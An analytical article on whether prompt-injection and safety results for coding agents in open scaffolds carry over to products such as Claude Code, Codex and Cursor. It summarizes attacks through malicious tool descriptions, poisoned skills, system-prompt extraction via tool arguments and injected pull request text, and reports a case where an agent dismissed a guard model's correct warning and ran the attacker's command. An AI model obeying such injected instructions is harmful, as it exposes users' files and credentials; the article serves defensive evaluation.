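Suppose a prompt injection causes a model to attempt to upload a private file. In mini-SWE-agent, nothing inspects the command, so the upload succeeds if the container has internet access. In Codex, a policy rule, the reviewer or the sandbox could each stop it. The mini-SWE-agent result would therefore overstate the risk to a Codex user, even though the model made the same mistake in both scaffolds.

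However, that user may have turned the defences off. Gemini CLI has a mode that approves every action, meant for automated scripts. Some safety tests deliberately use such settings. *HarnessSafe* (2026), for example, runs each product in the most permissive mode it supports without a person present. Its results are relevant to unattended agents but could overstate the risk for someone who reads every approval request.

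Defences also don't prevent some harms. A sandbox that lets an agent edit a project can't stop it from writing insecure code there. Findings about insecure code should therefore carry over to products better than findings about deleted system files.

A bare scaffold can understate risk too, because a product gives an attacker more to exploit. Codex extracts memories from past sessions, has an agent consolidate them, and adds them to new sessions. A test on a fresh machine leaves out these memories. Products also hold credentials, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites demonstrations in which injections in pull request titles and issue comments led to credential theft from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot agents. The same injections could not lead to credential theft in a test container that holds no credentials.

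### Six products attacked through their tools

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed direct test in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, which they have since updated with 2026 releases. They attacked Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. In their setup, the attacker had already persuaded the user to connect the agent to a malicious external tool, and the user asked only for a maze game. The tool's description was written to get the agent to call it, and its output contained an instruction to run a command. An attack counted as successful if the agent called its command tool with the attacker's command.

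On the older releases, the attack worked at least twice in ten attempts on every product–model pair. The researchers then ran some of the same models in newer releases. The table shows successes out of ten for two of them.

| Product | Sonnet 4, old release | Sonnet 4, new release | Sonnet 4.5, old release | Sonnet 4.5, new release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Cursor | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
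| Windsurf | 6 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Code | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The models stayed the same, so the updates to Cursor and Claude Code probably explain the different result. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the products now showing the model only the names of external tools at first, so the lure in the description never reaches the model. Barbaste and colleagues list what appears to be the same feature of Claude Code under tools, not safety, so a reader who compared only the products' safety layers would miss it.

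Ten attempts give a rough estimate. Zero successes in ten is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%.

Xie and colleagues call this separation of tool descriptions from the prompt the decisive defence and say the model's own resistance is not enough. Their results for newer models only partly support this. The product's design mattered a great deal for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the attack succeeded ten times out of ten in Cline, Windsurf and Trae but only three times in Cursor. The design made no visible difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which resisted all the attacks in every product tested, including Cline, where the attack still worked on older models.

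A defence can also work as designed and still fail to protect the user. In a case study on the older Claude Code, a smaller guard model correctly flagged the attacker's command as an injection. The malicious tool misled the main model, which treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

The researchers also adapted attacks from three research benchmarks, including AgentDojo, but these almost never worked on any product. This is only weak evidence that the products are safe, because a different attack succeeded on the same agents. It is also a limited test of the benchmarks, because the researchers rewrote the attacks' goals and put all the attacks in tool descriptions.

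### Imitating a product

A cheaper option is to imitate a product by giving a model the product's leaked system prompt. Xie and colleagues did this for all six agents to test an attack that makes an agent reveal its system prompt by asking for it as an argument to a tool. The attack beat every alternative on all six imitations.

On the real products, it did best on 18 of 25 product–model pairs. No attack extracted anything from five of the other seven. On the remaining two, Cursor and Copilot running Gemini 2.5 Pro, older attacks, in which the attacker simply asks for the prompt in chat, did better. The imitations therefore predicted the best attack in 18 of the 20 pairs where any attack worked.

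The imitations were a less reliable guide to whether a product would leak its prompt at all. On the imitation of Cursor, the text that the attack extracted from five models had an average similarity of 0.949 to the reference prompt. Since the maximum is 1, GPT-5, one of the five, must have scored at least 0.745, well above the 0.665 average of the best alternative attack. In the real Cursor, no attack extracted anything from GPT-5.

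### Do rankings survive the move to a product?

In the clearest comparison, *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran two models both in their makers' products and in OpenCode, and the models ranked in the same order in both settings. Like *CLAWSAFETY*, it tested poisoned skills. In the fixed attack, the skill contains the harmful content from the start. In the self-changing attack, the first task quietly alters the skill, and the harm comes when a later task reuses it. The last two columns count only runs in which the agent opened or ran the poisoned file.

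| Attack and model | Success in product | Success in OpenCode | Product, file used | OpenCode, file used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 27.4% | 35.1% | 41.3% | 40.5% |
| Fixed, GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 86.3% | 76.1% | 90.7% | 85.6% |
| Self-changing, Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 9.4% | 39.5% | 41.5% | 53.2% |
| Self-changing, GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 69.3% | 50.0% | 77.4% | 67.2% |

Opus was safer than GPT-5.4 everywhere. But Opus was less risky in Claude Code than in OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 was riskier in Codex than in OpenCode, so no single correction factor could convert OpenCode's results into results for products.

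Ning and colleagues credit Opus's low rate on the self-changing attack partly to Claude Code being a secure scaffold. Much of the advantage seems to come from the agent rarely using the poisoned file in Claude Code. Assuming no attack succeeded unless the agent used the file, it did so in about 23% of runs in Claude Code (9.4/41.5) and 74% in OpenCode (39.5/53.2). An update that made Claude Code better at using skills could remove this protection, and the researchers warn that better skill use may make more attacks succeed.

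In other comparisons, the models' order of vulnerability changed from one product to another. In the older Copilot, the attack by Xie and colleagues succeeded ten times against Sonnet 4 and twice against Sonnet 4.5. In Windsurf, Sonnet 4.5 was more vulnerable than Sonnet 4 in both releases.

Which product does better can also depend on the attack. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) ran identical malicious repositories through Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI with the same models. When the setup instructions pointed to an untrusted package source on an external website, Sonnet noticed in all ten Copilot CLI runs and in none of the Claude Code runs. When the source was on the user's own machine, Claude Code did better than Copilot CLI, with Opus noticing in all ten Claude Code runs. The paper attributes the first result to Copilot CLI's security-oriented prompt and the second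 to a pause in Claude Code before the command runs.

Some behaviour hardly depends on the scaffold. In *Step-Zero Attack*, Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents an archive that unpacked to more data than it declared. They tested six models in seven scaffolds, including mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and Codex, with automatic approvals. Of the 42 model–scaffold pairs, 32 exceeded a 4 MiB disk limit. Four of the models exceeded it in every scaffold and every round, so testing them in mini-SWE-agent alone would have given the same result. However, the agents did not know about the limit, and they also exceeded it with archives that declared their true size. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents unpack files without checking than that they are easily tricked.

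*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) found a similarly small role for the scaffold in everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant or answering email. It tested 12 models in Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi, with 53,100 runs in total. The model explained 75.5% of the variation in safety failures and the scaffold 4.7%. Claude Code had the highest failure rate and Codex the lowest, but they were only 3.0 percentage points apart. Pi fell between them despite having no built-in approval step or sandbox, probably because many of these failures, such as mentioning a private appointment in an email, are ones a sandbox doesn't prevent.

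Few of the tasks involved an attacker, so the result is little evidence about prompt injection. The safety scores are also rough. An answer could fail some safety criteria just by leaving something out, and human reviewers confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked. Several of the authors maintain OpenClaw, so they have an interest in how it compares.

*V³AST-Bench* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold matters more for the safety of stronger models than of weaker ones. It also shows that a well-defended product does not make all models equally safe. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 97.2% of the harmless task versions when run in Codex, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

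### Open scaffold or product?

With a minimal open scaffold, researchers can see everything the model receives, keep the code fixed and let others repeat the test. Such a scaffold may also be good enough for measuring capability. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared those two products with its default scaffolds. Neither product enabled Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 to complete longer tasks, though the comparison did not cover safety.

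Products are harder to study than university scaffolds. Xie and colleagues could not retest Copilot because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions. They also warn that hidden guard models may have affected their results. Researchers can also lose access to source code. Google is replacing Gemini CLI, whose code is public, with a closed program called Antigravity CLI.

The case for testing products is that they are what people use, and the updates to Cursor and Claude Code show how much tests on a bare scaffold can miss. *Your AI, My Shell* (2025) used 314 attacks and reports success rates of up to 84.1% in Cursor. That result was more useful than any figure from SWE-agent to a company deciding at the time whether to let Cursor run commands unattended.

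A product test still needs a suitable comparison. Guo and colleagues found that Cursor and Codeium refused fewer risky requests than two open scaffolds did and carried out more of them. But each product ran its own base model, so the difference may not be due to the scaffolds.

Some open scaffolds are products, which makes them better choices than mini-SWE-agent for studying agents in use, but only if the experiment's settings match those used in practice. Brennan, writing for OpenHands, says that people use the same open scaffold for production work and for safety research. OpenCode has about 184,000 stars on GitHub, and OpenClaw, which *CLAWSAFETY* attacked directly, has millions of users.

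Which side is right depends on the claim. One well-documented attack that succeeds against a product is enough to show that the product can be hijacked. To estimate how often this happens, researchers need to test a known version of the product with realistic settings. Open scaffolds are better for testing claims about a model's training. When researchers can use both, they learn much more by running the same model on the same cases in a product and an open scaffold, as Ning and colleagues did, than by testing either alone.

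### Questions to ask before applying a result

1. **Does the paper claim that a harm is possible, that it happens at a certain rate, or that one model is safer than another?** A rate is the least likely of these to carry over unchanged.
2. **Would the deployed agent's defences have stopped the harm, and are they on?** Check the settings that people in the organisation actually use, especially automatic approval.
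3. **Can the attacker's text reach the model?** A product may shorten it, label it as untrusted or never load it.
4. **What does the deployed agent have that the tested one lacked?** Look for saved memories, installed skills, credentials and access to other systems.
5. **Did the researchers adapt the attack to the agent?** A low success rate for a standard attack says little about an attacker who has studied the product.
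6. **Did the agent encounter the attack?** If it was safe only because it never opened the file, the next update could change the result.
7. **If the paper compares a product with an open scaffold, did both run the same model on the same cases?**
8. **Which version did the researchers test, and has anyone repeated the test since?** For a product that has changed substantially, rerun a few of the original attacks in an isolated copy before relying on the old figure.
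9. **How many attempts support the number?** Ten are enough to reveal a serious weakness but far too few to rule out a rare one.
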